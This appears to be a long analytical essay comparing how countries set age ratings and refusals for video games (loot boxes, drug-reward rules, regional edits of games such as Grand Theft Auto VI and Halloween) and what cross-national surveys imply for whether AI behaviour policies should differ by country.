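| Frequent mature or suggestive themes | 16+ | 16+ | 18 | 12+ | 16+ |
| Frequent alcohol, tobacco or drugs | 18+ | 18+ | 16 | 19+ | 18+ |
| Social media | 13+ | 13+ | 16 | 15+ | 16+ |
| Romantic AI companions | 18+ | 18+ | 18 | 19+ | 18+ |

A game with loot boxes and occasional realistic violence is rated 13+ by default, the higher of 9 for the loot boxes and 13 for the violence. It gets 16+ in Australia, 18 in Brazil, 12+ in South Korea and 16+ in Vietnam. The 16+ is due to the loot boxes in Australia and the violence in Vietnam. If the developer took out the loot boxes, the rating would fall to 13+ in Australia and 12 in Brazil, and the other ratings would stay the same.

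None of the five columns is the strictest in every row. Brazil has the highest threshold for loot boxes and suggestive themes but the lowest for frequent alcohol, tobacco or drugs. A policy that took the highest age in each row would be stricter than any single column. The largest gap is for loot boxes, which South Korea allows for all ages and Brazil restricts to adults. Every column gives frequent realistic violence its adult rating. South Korea's is a year higher because its adult category starts at 19, which the government raised from 18 in 2024.

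Brazil and Vietnam also put loot boxes and infrequent simulated gambling in opposite orders. Brazil rates games with loot boxes 18 and games with infrequent simulated gambling 12, while Vietnam rates them 12 and 16. A simpler explanation than a difference in values is that Brazil introduced its 18 rating for loot boxes in 2026 and left its rating for simulated gambling unchanged. Still, the reversal might look like a difference in values, as the one over *Call of Duty 2* and *The Sims 2* might, and there could be a principle behind Brazil's order, because loot boxes cost real money and simulated gambling need not.

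The last row comes from a broader descriptor, "Dating and Relationships", which Apple uses for dating apps and for any virtual companion that engages the user in sexual or romantic exchanges, "whether scripted or generated". The agreement in that row is weak evidence of public opinion in the five countries, because Apple wrote the descriptor, grouped artificial companions with dating apps for real people, and put the group in the adult category everywhere.

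Apple also bans some content from its store in every country, including explicit sexual content and prolonged graphic violence. Local thresholds apply to the content it allows.

### Apple's version of national rules

The table shows how Apple carries out national requirements, which can differ from what a board or a legislature decided. Australian Classification's *New mandatory classifications for gambling-like content in video games* explains that the M rating Australia requires for games with loot boxes only advises against play by children under 15. Apple turns this into a 16+, probably because its scale has nothing between 13 and 16. The rating also matters more on a phone than on a box, because Apple's parental controls use it. An Australian parent who sets a child's phone to the child's age may therefore be blocking a game that the law only advises against, and blocking it until the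 child is 16 instead of 15.

Apple has applied the Australian rule without waiting for the Australian board to decide on each game. Vixio's *Australia Toughens Game Ratings For Loot Boxes, Simulated Gambling* reported that Apple had added an "M (15+)" rating to *Genshin Impact*, a role-playing game, although the board's database had no matching entry.

Europe has no column, so Apple's default applies there. A new football game with paid player packs and nothing else of concern would be rated 9+ on an iPhone in Madrid, while PEGI's minimum for it is 16. The default also applies in Germany, Japan and the United States. Apple follows national thresholds only where it recognises a specific requirement to do so, so most of the disagreement between the best-known boards disappears in its store.

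An age table also leaves out other kinds of regulation. Brazil sets an age limit for loot boxes. South Korea rates them "all ages" but requires games sold there to disclose the odds of getting each item, according to Microsoft's guide.

A game's age rating can also differ within one country because the app stores use different questionnaires. In Australia, *The Sims FreePlay* was rated R 18+ on Android phones and 15+ on iPhones, according to *QwenSafe*.

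### When the answers are wrong

Both systems depend on what developers declare. If a developer leaves a descriptor out of D(g), every country calculates its rating from the same incomplete list, however carefully its board has chosen the thresholds.

Xiao tested this on Google's store in January 2023, using the warning that a game sells random items, or loot boxes. He drew 100 games at random from a list of 173, mostly high earners, that earlier studies had found to contain loot boxes, and checked each game's American and Danish pages. Only 29 had the warning. He played each of the other 71 for up to an hour and found loot boxes for sale in all of them. The American and Danish pages matched in every case, as expected if both came from a single set of answers.

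The 71% figure does not show how many developers lied, because some may never have been asked the question. IARC replied that it had introduced the warning to Google's store only in February 2022 and did not require it for games with earlier ratings, though it admitted that three games should have had it. Google asks developers to repeat the questionnaire when a change to the game would alter their answers, but a new question on the form does not change the game, so the developer of an old game might never see it. Xiao objected that all 71 games had been updated since then, and that parents cannot know when a game was first rated. He also quickly found 11 unlabelled games released after February 2022, though IARC said that many of these had applied for their ratings before the change. The study does show that parents could not rely on a missing label.

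IARC's corrections were prompt but narrow. Xiao reported 84 games, including 13 from outside the main sample, and IARC agreed to label 79. It rejected the other five, one of them after its staff had examined a different game. Xiao thought the loot boxes were obvious in three of the remaining four. IARC labelled the English version of *Castle Clash*, which Xiao had reported, but not the other 14 versions on sale, which had more than 35 million downloads between them. In a 2025 study of British practice, published by the Royal Society, Xiao and colleagues concluded that the industry's self-regulation of loot boxes "has failed again".

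Australia, Brazil and PEGI now set minimum age ratings for games with loot boxes, so leaving loot boxes out of the questionnaire can lower a game's rating by many years. This gives developers more reason to leave them out. Some games with simulated gambling already had the wrong age ratings in 2023, when two of the 13 casino-style games in Xiao's sample were rated PEGI 3 and E for Everyone.

The audit of Australian app ratings by Marcus Carter's team at the University of Sydney is better evidence that rules go unenforced, because it counted only games updated since the new law began. The maximum penalty is about $6,000, and some of these games earn millions of dollars a day.

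The team also found that 30 of 31 top-earning games were listed with conflicting ages in different places. *Gardenscapes*, a puzzle game, was G in Google's store, 4+ in Apple's and 16+ in its own privacy policy, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Loot boxes are still rife in kids’ mobile games*. The count of 30 overstates the problem a little, because an age in a privacy policy usually concerns consent to data collection, not the game's content.

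Loot boxes are easy to overlook, but there are signs that ratings for violence may be wrong too. *Detecting and Characterising Mobile App Metamorphosis in Google Play Store* (2024) compared Australian ratings from 2018 and 2023 and found 26 games that had moved down from M to PG. Fourteen of them had gun violence in their icons. PG allows mild violence, so an icon alone cannot prove that a rating is wrong, but a rating board would probably want to check those games.

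Google has used human reviewers in one part of its store. It used to let developers certify their own apps for its family category. After Sun and colleagues told its privacy team what they had found in children's apps, Google began to require apps in that category to have a badge from teachers and specialists. Human review is feasible for a limited children's section but much harder for a whole store.

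### Games made by players

Roblox is harder to rate because it is a platform where users build games for one another, so its content keeps changing. PEGI used to rate the whole platform 7. In 2022 it replaced the age with a "parental guidance" label, explaining that Roblox is a platform with diverse content and not a single game. When Xiao asked IARC to add the loot box warning, IARC similarly replied that it did not rate Roblox as a game.

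The alternative is to rate each user's creation separately. In September 2025 Roblox and IARC announced on Business Wire that they would do this, with players seeing ESRB ratings in the United States, USK ratings in Germany, GRAC ratings in South Korea and so on. These ratings were to replace Roblox's own labels "when implemented". In August 2026, Roblox's *Content maturity and compliance* still told creators to use the company's own questionnaire and its four labels, Minimal, Mild, Moderate and Restricted. There are no results from the switch to judge yet.

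The method can work for games made by users. *Fortnite*, another game in which players build and publish their own worlds, already requires an IARC questionnaire for each new world, according to Epic Games' *Creative Islands*.

Roblox already uses much of the same logic. Creators must answer according to "the most mature or extreme content players can encounter", which is the maximum rule. The labels mean the same thing in most countries, but nobody in South Korea, Saudi Arabia or Turkey can play a Restricted game. Roblox allows more precise control over loot boxes. A game can check through Roblox's servers whether a player lives somewhere that restricts paid random items and, if so, hide only those items.

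Roblox also enforces honest answers more strongly than Australia does with its fine. If Roblox's moderators find that a label is wrong, they can remove it, which closes the game to everyone until the creator corrects the answers.

In the questionnaire, creators describe only what they made themselves. Their answers leave out clothing and accessories that players bring in, so an accurate label can still miss some of what a child sees.

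The second is a question about "sensitive issues", such as immigration or gun control. Roblox acknowledges that what counts as sensitive varies by place and tells creators to answer "from your local perspective". The answer therefore depends on the creator's country, not the player's, whereas the formula assumes that everyone would describe the game the same way and that countries differ only over ages. If a Swedish creator sees nothing divisive in a game about vaccination and answers no, that answer also applies to players in Texas.

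Roblox also asks whether players can interact with generative AI. It calls the interaction "extended" if the AI remembers earlier sessions, or if the main purpose of the game is to talk to an AI character without a time limit. These questions cover the form of the conversation, but the creator cannot list its content because the model has not generated it yet. A developer who declared "infrequent realistic violence" for an AI assistant would be predicting how the model will respond to millions of people, and the accuracy of that prediction would depend on how well the model follows its behaviour policy.

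## What do publishers do when one country refuses a game?

A publisher whose game gets a high age rating can still sell it to adults. If a board refuses to classify the game, the publisher has to change it for everyone, make a separate version for that country, or not sell it there. Different publishers have made each of these choices in response to one Australian rule about drugs, so that rule is useful for comparing the drawbacks of each choice and who bears them.

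### A ban on rewarding players for taking drugs

Under the Australian Government's *Guidelines for the Classification of Computer Games 2023*, in force since September 2024, the Classification Board must refuse any game that contains "illicit or proscribed drug use related to incentives or rewards" or in which players take drugs in a detailed and realistic way. Players may not take illegal drugs at all in games rated MA 15+ or lower, but may do so in the adult category, R 18+, if they gain nothing by it.

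The gain has to be an advantage in play. App stores also ask developers about such gains. Google's help page *Incentives for Illegal Drugs* gives super-speed, a more powerful weapon and easier progress through the game as examples. A plot about the drug trade would not normally count, so a game can contain many drugs and still be sold in Australia. Australian Classification lists *Grand Theft Auto V* (2013) as R 18+ for high-impact themes and drug use, and the space game *Starfield* (2023) as R 18+ for "interactive drug use".

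The guidelines are more lenient about other rewards. A game for adults may offer nudity as a prize or reward killing, although rewarding killing can lead the Board to judge the violence as stronger.

The official reason for judging games more harshly than films is that players take part, actively and repeatedly. A game may therefore affect people more than a film with the same content and do more harm, "particularly to minors". But the R 18+ category already keeps such games from children. The argument for refusing them to adults may be that rewarding a player for taking a drug amounts to encouraging drug use, which the guidelines list as a separate ground for refusal. That argument is unconvincing for a crime game in which the player also profits from robbery and murder.

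The Conversation published a broader criticism that Australia bans games for depictions of drugs that it would accept in film or television. This may change, because the government is reviewing its classification standards. One suggestion is to "remove the harsher judgement of video games' interactivity", according to Plunkett (2026), in *[Very Australian Voice] 🎵 Tale As Old As Tooiimmeee 🎵*.

### *Fallout 3*: one change for the whole world

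In 2008 the Board refused *Fallout 3*, a role-playing game set after a nuclear war, in which players could use morphine. The developer, Bethesda, kept the drug in the game but renamed it Med-X to get around the ban, according to *Upcoming Halloween Game Banned In Australia Over Drugs* (Zwiezen, 2026). Med-X is fictional, so no law prohibits it.

Bethesda made the change in every country, in effect adopting a strictest-common policy for this one item. Pete Hines, who ran its public relations, said at the time that the company wanted to avoid confusion between territories and did not want Australians to think they had a cut version.

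The name change took little work because it only replaced a piece of text. Bethesda did not have to redesign anything, and it had one version to test and support instead of two. Players lost little, too. Zwiezen points out that the new name altered the lore of the series, which some fans care about, but most people who played *Fallout 3* in Europe or America probably didn't know that an Australian board had influenced it. This is a drawback of worldwide changes, because players can't object to a restriction they have never heard of. In this case, nobody in their own country had asked for the restriction.

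Before 2013, Australia had no adult category for games, so the Board had to refuse any game that was too strong for MA 15+. This caused many refusals, and Plunkett calls *Fallout 3* the most prominent casualty. But the R 18+ category also bans rewards for drug use. If a game gave players an advantage for using morphine, as *Fallout 3* did, its developer would still have to change something today.

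Inventing a drug does not always work either. The Board refused *Saints Row IV* (2013), a comedy about an alien invasion, partly because of an optional mission in which the player took "alien narcotics" and gained superpowers. Calling the substance a narcotic probably made refusal more likely. A developer cannot tell from the two cases how different a drug must be from a real one before the rule stops applying.

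### Separate versions for Australia

The publisher of *Saints Row IV* removed the mission from the Australian version and kept it elsewhere. Australians lost a small part of the story, and reportedly also some online play, which had nothing to do with drugs. The game lets two people play through the story together online, but players with the Australian version could not reportedly do this with anyone who had the international one. This also affected people abroad who had friends in Australia.

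*Grand Theft Auto VI*, released on 19 November 2026, is a recent example of a game with a local version. In most countries, players can collect cocaine and take it to boost their character's stamina for about 30 seconds. Multiplayer.it's *GTA 6 rimuove la cocaina in Australia e Nuova Zelanda* reported that Australian players cannot do this. Story scenes involving cocaine remain because they give the player no advantage. Players can still drink and smoke, and they can get the stamina boost from adrenaline instead.

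The edit follows the rule closely and shows how little the rule does. An Australian adult can still watch the characters take cocaine and can still get the same physical advantage from another substance. The edit removes only the connection between the two. That makes some sense if the rule is meant to stop games from teaching people that drugs are useful, but it achieves almost nothing if the rule is meant to protect people from depictions of drug use.

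European raters had evidently noticed the same feature. *Can You Snort Cocaine in GTA VI?* (Berriex, 2026) reports that a PEGI description, since withdrawn, mentioned that players could carry illegal drugs and use them freely. As with *Balatro*, the game's content was not in dispute.

A dataminer who examined the game's files before release found the best public clue to the size of the edit. On the PlayStation 5, the game's data comes in 32 chunks, and the console downloads only the ones it needs. Two chunks, of about 1.28 gigabytes and 704 kilobytes, have "restofworld" in their names. VGC's *GTA 6 may be censored in Australia and other regions, dataminer suggests* (2026) reported that the version distributed in Australia and New Zealand lacks the smaller one. The dataminer guessed that the larger one may contain material left out of the Japanese version.

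Nobody has confirmed that the small file contains the cocaine. If it does, Rockstar, the developer, built one game with detachable parts and left one out, which would be much easier than maintaining two games. File size is still a poor measure of the work involved, because removing even a small item means making sure that no mission depends on it, that nothing else in the game refers to it, and that later updates do not put it back.

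Online services make local differences even easier, because a company can block a feature in one country (geoblocking) without making a separate copy of the game. In July 2026, Rockstar stopped Australian players of *GTA Online* from gambling in the game's casino, which had been open for seven years. Zwiezen writes that recent regulatory changes were believed to be the reason. Geoblocking also lets a company take a feature away from people who already have it.

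### Local versions that reach the wrong people

*Grand Theft Auto VI* went on sale at midnight local time, so New Zealanders could start playing twelve hours before Poles. Some players abroad posed as New Zealanders to start early. On an Xbox, they only had to change the console's region setting. On a PlayStation 5, they had to create a New Zealand account and buy the game from that country's store, which sold the edited version. Petryszyn (2026) reported in *Chcieli przechytrzyć Rockstara. Teraz mają ocenzurowaną wersję GTA 6* that switching back to a Polish account does not restore the item missing from that version. PC Format's *GTA 6* (2026) described the same problem.

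These players lost a minor bonus by trying to get the game early. The PlayStation store assigned the version by where the buyer's account was registered, and the version then stayed with the purchase, so a Pole playing in Poland got an edit made for Australian law. An Australian who buys the game through a foreign account could presumably get the version with cocaine. The Conversation similarly noted that digital distribution has made refused games easier to get.

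New Zealanders have more reason to complain, because they got the Australian version even though, as Petryszyn notes, Australia's rule on drug rewards does not apply in New Zealand. In *Illegal video games*, a post on the website of New Zealand's Classification Office, Phoebe (2026) explains that the law there requires a classification only for games sold as physical copies. The office has banned a few games for reasons such as promoting sexual violence or terrorism, but Phoebe says illegal content does not mean games like *Grand Theft Auto*.

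Rockstar has not explained why it included New Zealand. Publishers often treat Australia and New Zealand as one market, and a single version for both would save some work. Whatever the reason, the edit covers a sales region rather than a single jurisdiction. For New Zealanders, it works like a strictest-common policy, because they get the version made to meet Australia's rule.

### *Halloween: The Game*: no sale

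In *Halloween: The Game*, based on the horror films, one player controls the masked murderer Michael Myers and the others try to survive. Players can smoke marijuana to see where Myers is, according to a Guardian report that Plunkett quotes. The Board refused the game in early August 2026. Australian Classification's *Statement on Halloween* gives one reason, that using the drug "provides a gameplay advantage to the player". Nobody may now sell, hire, advertise or import the game in Australia.

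The developer, IllFonic, announced the refusal on 9 August, a month before the planned release. It pointed out that the Board had not objected to Myers or to the killings. It also said it could not sell the game, on disc or as a download, in Australia or New Zealand.

Within a week, New Zealand's classification office told IllFonic that it could sell the game there as a download after all. Press Start's *Halloween* (2026) quotes the company's explanation for its mistake. While arranging to sell boxed copies in Australia and New Zealand, IllFonic had learned that the Australian board's rating took precedence over the IARC rating used for downloads, and it had concluded that a refusal blocked both formats in both countries. But nobody had submitted the game to the New Zealand office, according to Piwoński (2026), in *Gra Halloween jednak zadebiutuje w Nowej Zelandii*. The refusal still prevents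 a boxed release in New Zealand.

For several days, New Zealanders could not pre-order a game that was legal for them to download, because IllFonic had misunderstood how one country's decision affected another. The company had no commercial reason to give up the New Zealand market. A company that serves many countries will make this kind of mistake fairly often. It will also tend to block too much, because it can be penalized for selling a banned product but will only receive complaints for failing to sell a legal one.

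Saving Content's *Halloween* (2026) reported that the game came out elsewhere on 8 September. Before the release, Notebookcheck's *Halloween* noted that IllFonic had not said whether it would change the game for Australia. Piwoński wrote that the situation there could change if the company edited or resubmitted the game.

Rockstar solved a very similar problem by leaving out one item, but that would be harder to do for one country in *Halloween*, which is mainly a game that people play against each other. If smoking marijuana did not show Australians the killer, they would be at a disadvantage in matches with everyone else. IllFonic could keep them in separate matches, which might leave too few players to fill a game, or it could change the mechanic worldwide. The second option seems easy, because some other object could reveal where the killer is, much as adrenaline stands in for cocaine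 in *Grand Theft Auto VI*. That makes not selling the game at all look like an overreaction to one mechanic. IllFonic said that it had made "every effort" to get a rating, but its announcement did not explain what it had tried.

A publisher can also appeal the refusal. Plunkett names *Disco Elysium* and *RimWorld* among the games that entered Australia after an edit or an appeal. *Disco Elysium* is a detective game whose hero can drink and take drugs to improve his abilities. In 2021 the Classification Review Board overturned the game's refusal on appeal because the drugs also harm the hero, which gives players a reason to avoid them. A successful appeal leaves the game intact for everyone, but it takes time that a developer a month from release may not have.

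An AI company can also choose not to offer its assistant, or one of the assistant's features, in a country whose rules it can't or won't follow. This option belongs alongside the three kinds of behaviour policy because a company that finds a local rule too expensive or objectionable doesn't have to choose between obeying it and imposing it on everyone.

### Who pays for each choice

| Choice | What Australians lose | What players elsewhere lose | What the publisher pays for |
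|---|---|---|---|
| One change everywhere (*Fallout 3*) | The name of a real drug | The name of a real drug | A small edit |
| Local version (*Grand Theft Auto VI*) | One item, with a substitute available | The same item, for New Zealanders and some early buyers | A second version to test and support |
| Local version of a game with online co-operative play (*Saints Row IV*) | A mission, and playing with friends abroad | Playing with friends in Australia | A second version to test and support |
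| No sale (*Halloween*) | The whole game | Boxed copies, in New Zealand | Lost sales |

None of these publishers has released figures for what a separate version cost, but the basic economics are simple. Most of the cost is fixed, because the publisher has to edit, test and submit the version however few people buy it. Let F be that fixed cost, p the profit on each copy and n the number of copies the publisher would sell in the country. A separate version is worth making when

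p × n > F

Suppose a publisher earns $30 a copy and a separate version for Australia costs $150,000. The publisher must sell 5,000 copies there to break even. These figures are invented, but with any plausible ones, *Grand Theft Auto VI* would easily sell enough copies and many small games would not. Players of niche games are therefore more likely than players of blockbusters to lose the whole game instead of one item.

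Changing the game worldwide avoids most of the fixed cost of a separate version but imposes the loss on many more players. Suppose the game sells two million copies worldwide, and the average buyer would have valued the unedited game ten cents more. The players together lose $200,000, which is more than the separate version would have cost. But hardly anyone will refuse to buy a game over a ten-cent difference, so the publisher loses almost no sales and has little reason to avoid the change. Publishers will therefore choose worldwide changes more often than their players would want.

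The change to *Fallout 3* probably did no harm, because few players would have paid to have the word "morphine" back. Such changes become a problem when the content matters more, or when a publisher makes many of them for many countries. An AI developer has the same incentive, and its users may not notice what they have lost because of another country's rule.

F depends partly on when the developer learns about the rule. Rockstar has sold edited games in Australia for more than twenty years. According to VGC, the Australian versions of *Grand Theft Auto III* and *Vice City* had content involving prostitutes removed. Multiplayer.it reports that the cocaine item was never part of the Australian version of the new game, so Rockstar had dealt with the problem before release. IllFonic was dealing with it a month before launch, when the date had already been announced and boxed copies were on the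 way.

How hard a game is to edit also depends on how much the rest of it relies on the forbidden part. A name or an inventory item is easy to replace, but removing a mission leaves a gap in the story. Anything that affects matches between players in different countries is harder to change, because an edit made for one country also changes the game for players elsewhere.

Most conversations with an AI assistant have only one user, so this last difficulty seldom arises. Adding a local rule to the standing instructions also takes little work, but testing it is likely to take more. Rockstar can check that an item is gone by looking in the inventory, but an AI developer has to find out whether the model follows the new rule however people phrase their requests, and whether it has started refusing requests the rule doesn't cover. The developer has to repeat these tests for every country with its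 own rule each time it releases a new model.

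## Do people in different countries disagree about AI output as rating boards do about games?

People disagree a great deal about what AI systems should say, but studies that compare countries find that much of this disagreement is between people within the same country. Game ratings can't show whether the same is true of games, because each board publishes one rating for its whole territory. Games and AI systems also differ in other ways, some of which weaken the case for national rules and some of which strengthen it.

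### How an AI answer differs from a game

Every buyer of a game gets the same violence and swearing, so a country needs one standard for it. An AI system can write a gory story for one user and a gentle one for another. A user's request is usually better evidence of what that user will tolerate than the average opinion in their country, which weakens the case for national rules. This argument does not cover content the user did not request, such as unprompted flirting, because the developer then has to guess what the user would want.

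Most age ratings only guide parents, while an AI behaviour policy also binds adults. This difference weakens the case for local restrictions and strengthens the case for local permissions. Most disagreements between boards are irrelevant to adult users. If one board rates a game 12 and another rates it 16, they agree that adults may play it. The gap could justify different rules for 14-year-olds in the two countries, but not for their parents. A mistaken rule also does more damage when it binds adults. If a developer's global policy forbids something that one country lets its adults read, those adults have a good argument for a local exception.

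People also act on an AI system's answers, which they rarely do with the content of a game. Someone who asks an assistant how to end a tenancy may send a notice the same day, and the correct notice depends on the country's law. This strengthens the case for answers that differ by country, but the rules need not differ, because a single worldwide policy could require the system to apply the law where the user lives.

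Some risks of AI have no counterpart in games. A violent game sold in Sweden endangers nobody in Japan, but if an AI system gave someone in Sweden instructions for a biological weapon, people in Japan could die. A stricter rule in Japan would not protect them. There is hardly any reason for rules about such risks to vary by country, so the minimum rules shared by all countries should cover them.

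An age rating is a point on a scale, so two boards can differ only in how strict they are. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as covering background values as well as explicit rules, and people can disagree about values without either side being stricter. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. Applying the strictest standard everywhere would not settle which reply to give. That strengthens the case for letting answers vary, but whether they should vary by country or by person depends on whether people disagree mainly between countries or within them.

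### How much a national policy can achieve

Suppose every user has an ideal level of strictness, and a user's dissatisfaction is the squared distance between that ideal and the actual policy. Let W be the variance of the ideals within countries, and B the variance of the countries' averages around the world average. A single worldwide policy set at the world average leaves an average dissatisfaction of B + W. If the developer instead gives each country a policy set at its own average, W remains. National policies therefore remove this share of the dissatisfaction:

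B / (B + W)

For example, if two equally large countries have average ideals of 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2 within each, then B is 1 and W is 4, so national policies remove a fifth of the dissatisfaction. The rest comes from disagreement within each country, and only settings that individual users choose could reduce it.

Two countries can choose opposite rules even when the country accounts for a low share of the variation. Suppose 40% of people in one country and 60% in the other want an assistant to refuse a certain request. B is then 0.01 and W is 0.24, so the country accounts for 4% of the variation, but a majority vote in each country would produce opposite rules. Each national rule would go against the wishes of 40% of the people it covers, while a single rule for both countries would go against the wishes of 50%. Two rating boards could disagree for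 the same reason, and their ratings would make the countries look much further apart than their people are.

### Offensive comments

The comparison that covers the most countries uses text written by people. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found social media comments in English. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale, and each of the 4,554 comments got ratings from at least three people in each of eight regions. *D3CODE* measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

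| Region | Agreement within the region | Agreement with other regions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| Arab countries | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

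Averaged over the eight regions, agreement was about 0.12 within a region and 0.10 across regions. Knowing that two people come from the same region therefore does little to help predict whether the same comments will offend them, and in the Sinosphere it doesn't help at all.

The numbers are low partly because of the comments chosen. The researchers picked half of them because earlier raters had been likely to disagree about them, and another 40% because they mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. Including more comments that were clearly harmless or vile would probably have raised agreement in both columns. Each region also contains two to four countries, so some disagreement between countries counts as disagreement within a region.

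Agreement varied more widely when people were grouped by moral values instead of region. Participants filled in a questionnaire about values such as loyalty, equality and respect for authority, and the researchers put people with similar answers together, forming six groups. Agreement was 0.18 in one group, higher than in any region, and 0.07 in another, lower than in any region.

The eight regions sometimes split evenly. One comment asked whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage changed God's law. Majorities in North America, Latin America, the Arab countries and the Indian cultural sphere found it offensive, and majorities in the other four regions did not. A regional majority could be two people out of three, and another three people might have reversed it. These splits may therefore not show regional disagreement, even though they resemble disagreements between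 rating boards.

Davani and colleagues warn against basing policy on their results. They write that if a group finds more content offensive, that does not necessarily mean moderation rules should differ for that group. They also cite a similar result from a 2018 study by Salminen and colleagues, whose title states that the interpretation of online hate "varies by country, but more by individual".

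### Replies from chatbots

In a study closer to the question, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for a funny wedding toast, and picked a favourite from four replies to each. Three replies represented the two ends and the middle of a dimension of values, and the fourth was the ordinary reply of Llama, Meta's model.

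The analysis covers two dimensions, which applied to 70% of the requests. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression. Political scientists derived them from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, because they explain much of the difference between countries in its results. If national values shaped what people want from a chatbot, the effect should have appeared on these dimensions.

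Each person received a score from 0 to 1 on each dimension, and the scores were spread in much the same way in all five countries. Most people were near the middle, but in every country a substantial share leaned clearly towards each combination of values. In the formula, B was small and W was large.

Zhang and colleagues suspect the requests were too mundane to divide countries. The World Values Survey covers God, abortion and homosexuality, and people who disagree about all three may still want the same packing list. The result therefore supports a single worldwide policy for ordinary requests but provides little evidence about contested ones.

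The finding also depends on which answers the analysis counts. The main results leave out every case in which someone picked Llama's ordinary reply, which happened 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. This large difference between countries may not come from values. All the replies were originally in English, and the ordinary one may have lost more in translation than the others. Someone choosing at random would have picked it 25% of the time, so the Indian figure may also include more careless answers.

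Two other well-known studies cover more countries but cannot separate B from W. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four replies to each of five to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might differ. A model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

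OpenAI did not break the 80% down by country, and the sample was poorly suited to it. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and the other countries averaged fewer than 40 participants each. All participants had to read English. The ranking model had also learned from earlier human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that disagreements among participants reveal "cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone", but does not quantify them.

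*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 models and rated the replies. The participants chose their own topics and so rated different output, which means that a difference between two countries' ratings could come from the questions people asked.

Before the conversations, participants rated how important they found various qualities in an AI model on a scale from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Alignment with values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Participants broadly agreed that a model should be accurate, but disagreed about whether its values mattered. A localised policy assumes that users want an assistant to reflect values like theirs, and many of these participants did not care much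 about that.

### Advice about a particular place

People's judgements of a situation can depend more on where it takes place than on who is judging. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) collected 4,098 judgements from 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read about social dilemmas of the kind people bring to chatbots, in which someone's preference conflicts with a local custom. In one example from the dataset, a diner in an American restaurant would rather round up the bill than tip 15 to 20%. Participants said what they would do and what would be socially appropriate.

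The country where the scenario was set predicted respondents' answers better than their home country did. People from different places evidently agree that a visitor should behave differently in different places. A single worldwide policy can accommodate this by having the assistant explain the local custom, without changing the rules for users in each country.

Participants agreed least with one another when a scenario was set in their own country. They may know their own customs well enough to see the exceptions, but rely on the same few stereotypes about foreign customs. Borah and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. If this explanation is right, a developer in California who asks Americans what Indians find acceptable will get more uniform answers than Indians would give, and may write a local rule that many Indians reject.

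### A shared order with different cut-offs

Nobody appears to have tested whether people in different countries judge AI output the way rating boards judge games, ranking it in largely the same order but with different cut-offs. A test would need people in several countries to judge the same AI answers, ranging from mild to extreme, and say which ones an assistant should refuse to give an adult and which it should withhold from a 14-year-old. Researchers could then check separately whether countries rank the answers in the same order and where each would draw the line. In existing studies, people mostly say which reply they prefer or how much it offends them, so the results don't show where they would draw that line.

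Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) ran the closest study, *CompanionSim*. They showed 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria transcripts of conversations between a chatbot and a simulated user. Each person rated the chatbot in ten transcripts on how likable and humanlike it was and how much they would trust it, emotionally and practically. Most transcripts included companion-like behavior, such as the chatbot claiming to have feelings or addressing the user as a romantic partner.

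Companion behaviour lowered all four ratings slightly, with regression coefficients between −0.03 and −0.06, and this effect did not differ significantly between countries. But Nigerians rated chatbots highest overall, followed by Indians, while Americans and Britons gave similar, lower ratings. If these ratings reflect tolerance, people in the four countries would rank the chatbots similarly but set different thresholds for what is acceptable.

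The evidence for that is weak. When the average effect is so small, a study can easily miss a country that reacts twice as strongly as another. High marks may also reflect how people use questionnaires. In Davani and colleagues' study, every comment was in English, yet participants in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they did not understand about 6% of the comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere.

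*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that humanlike design affects trust and engagement differently around the world. If a design makes people trust a chatbot more in one country and less in another, the two countries rank designs in different orders, and no choice of cut-offs on a single ranking would suit both.

In *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a survey about using AI for emotional support, British and American respondents had the most favourable views and Dutch respondents the least favourable. Views in Germany, France and Spain did not differ significantly. A separate rule for each of those three countries would have little basis in public opinion, at least on this subject.

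Only one small study directly addresses how cautious an answer should be. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), 57 people compared AI replies to provocative prompts with versions edited to reduce risk, and preferred the edited version 66.8% of the time. People whose first language was South Asian were 50% less likely than native English speakers to prefer it, and speakers of Latin-based languages were 30% less likely. That would be a substantial difference in cut-offs if it held up, but the language groups were small enough that a few individuals could have produced it.

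### What people think AI should be allowed to produce

Opinion polls cover many more countries, but respondents judge kinds of content rather than actual answers. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank, commissioned a survey of 33 countries in October 2024. Deepfakes of politicians (fabricated but realistic images or recordings) were the least popular kind of AI content. The think tank's director, Jacob Mchangama, reports in FIRE's *People want AI regulation* that no more than 38% of people in any country approved of them. In every country, fewer than half supported AI content that offends religious beliefs or insults the national flag.

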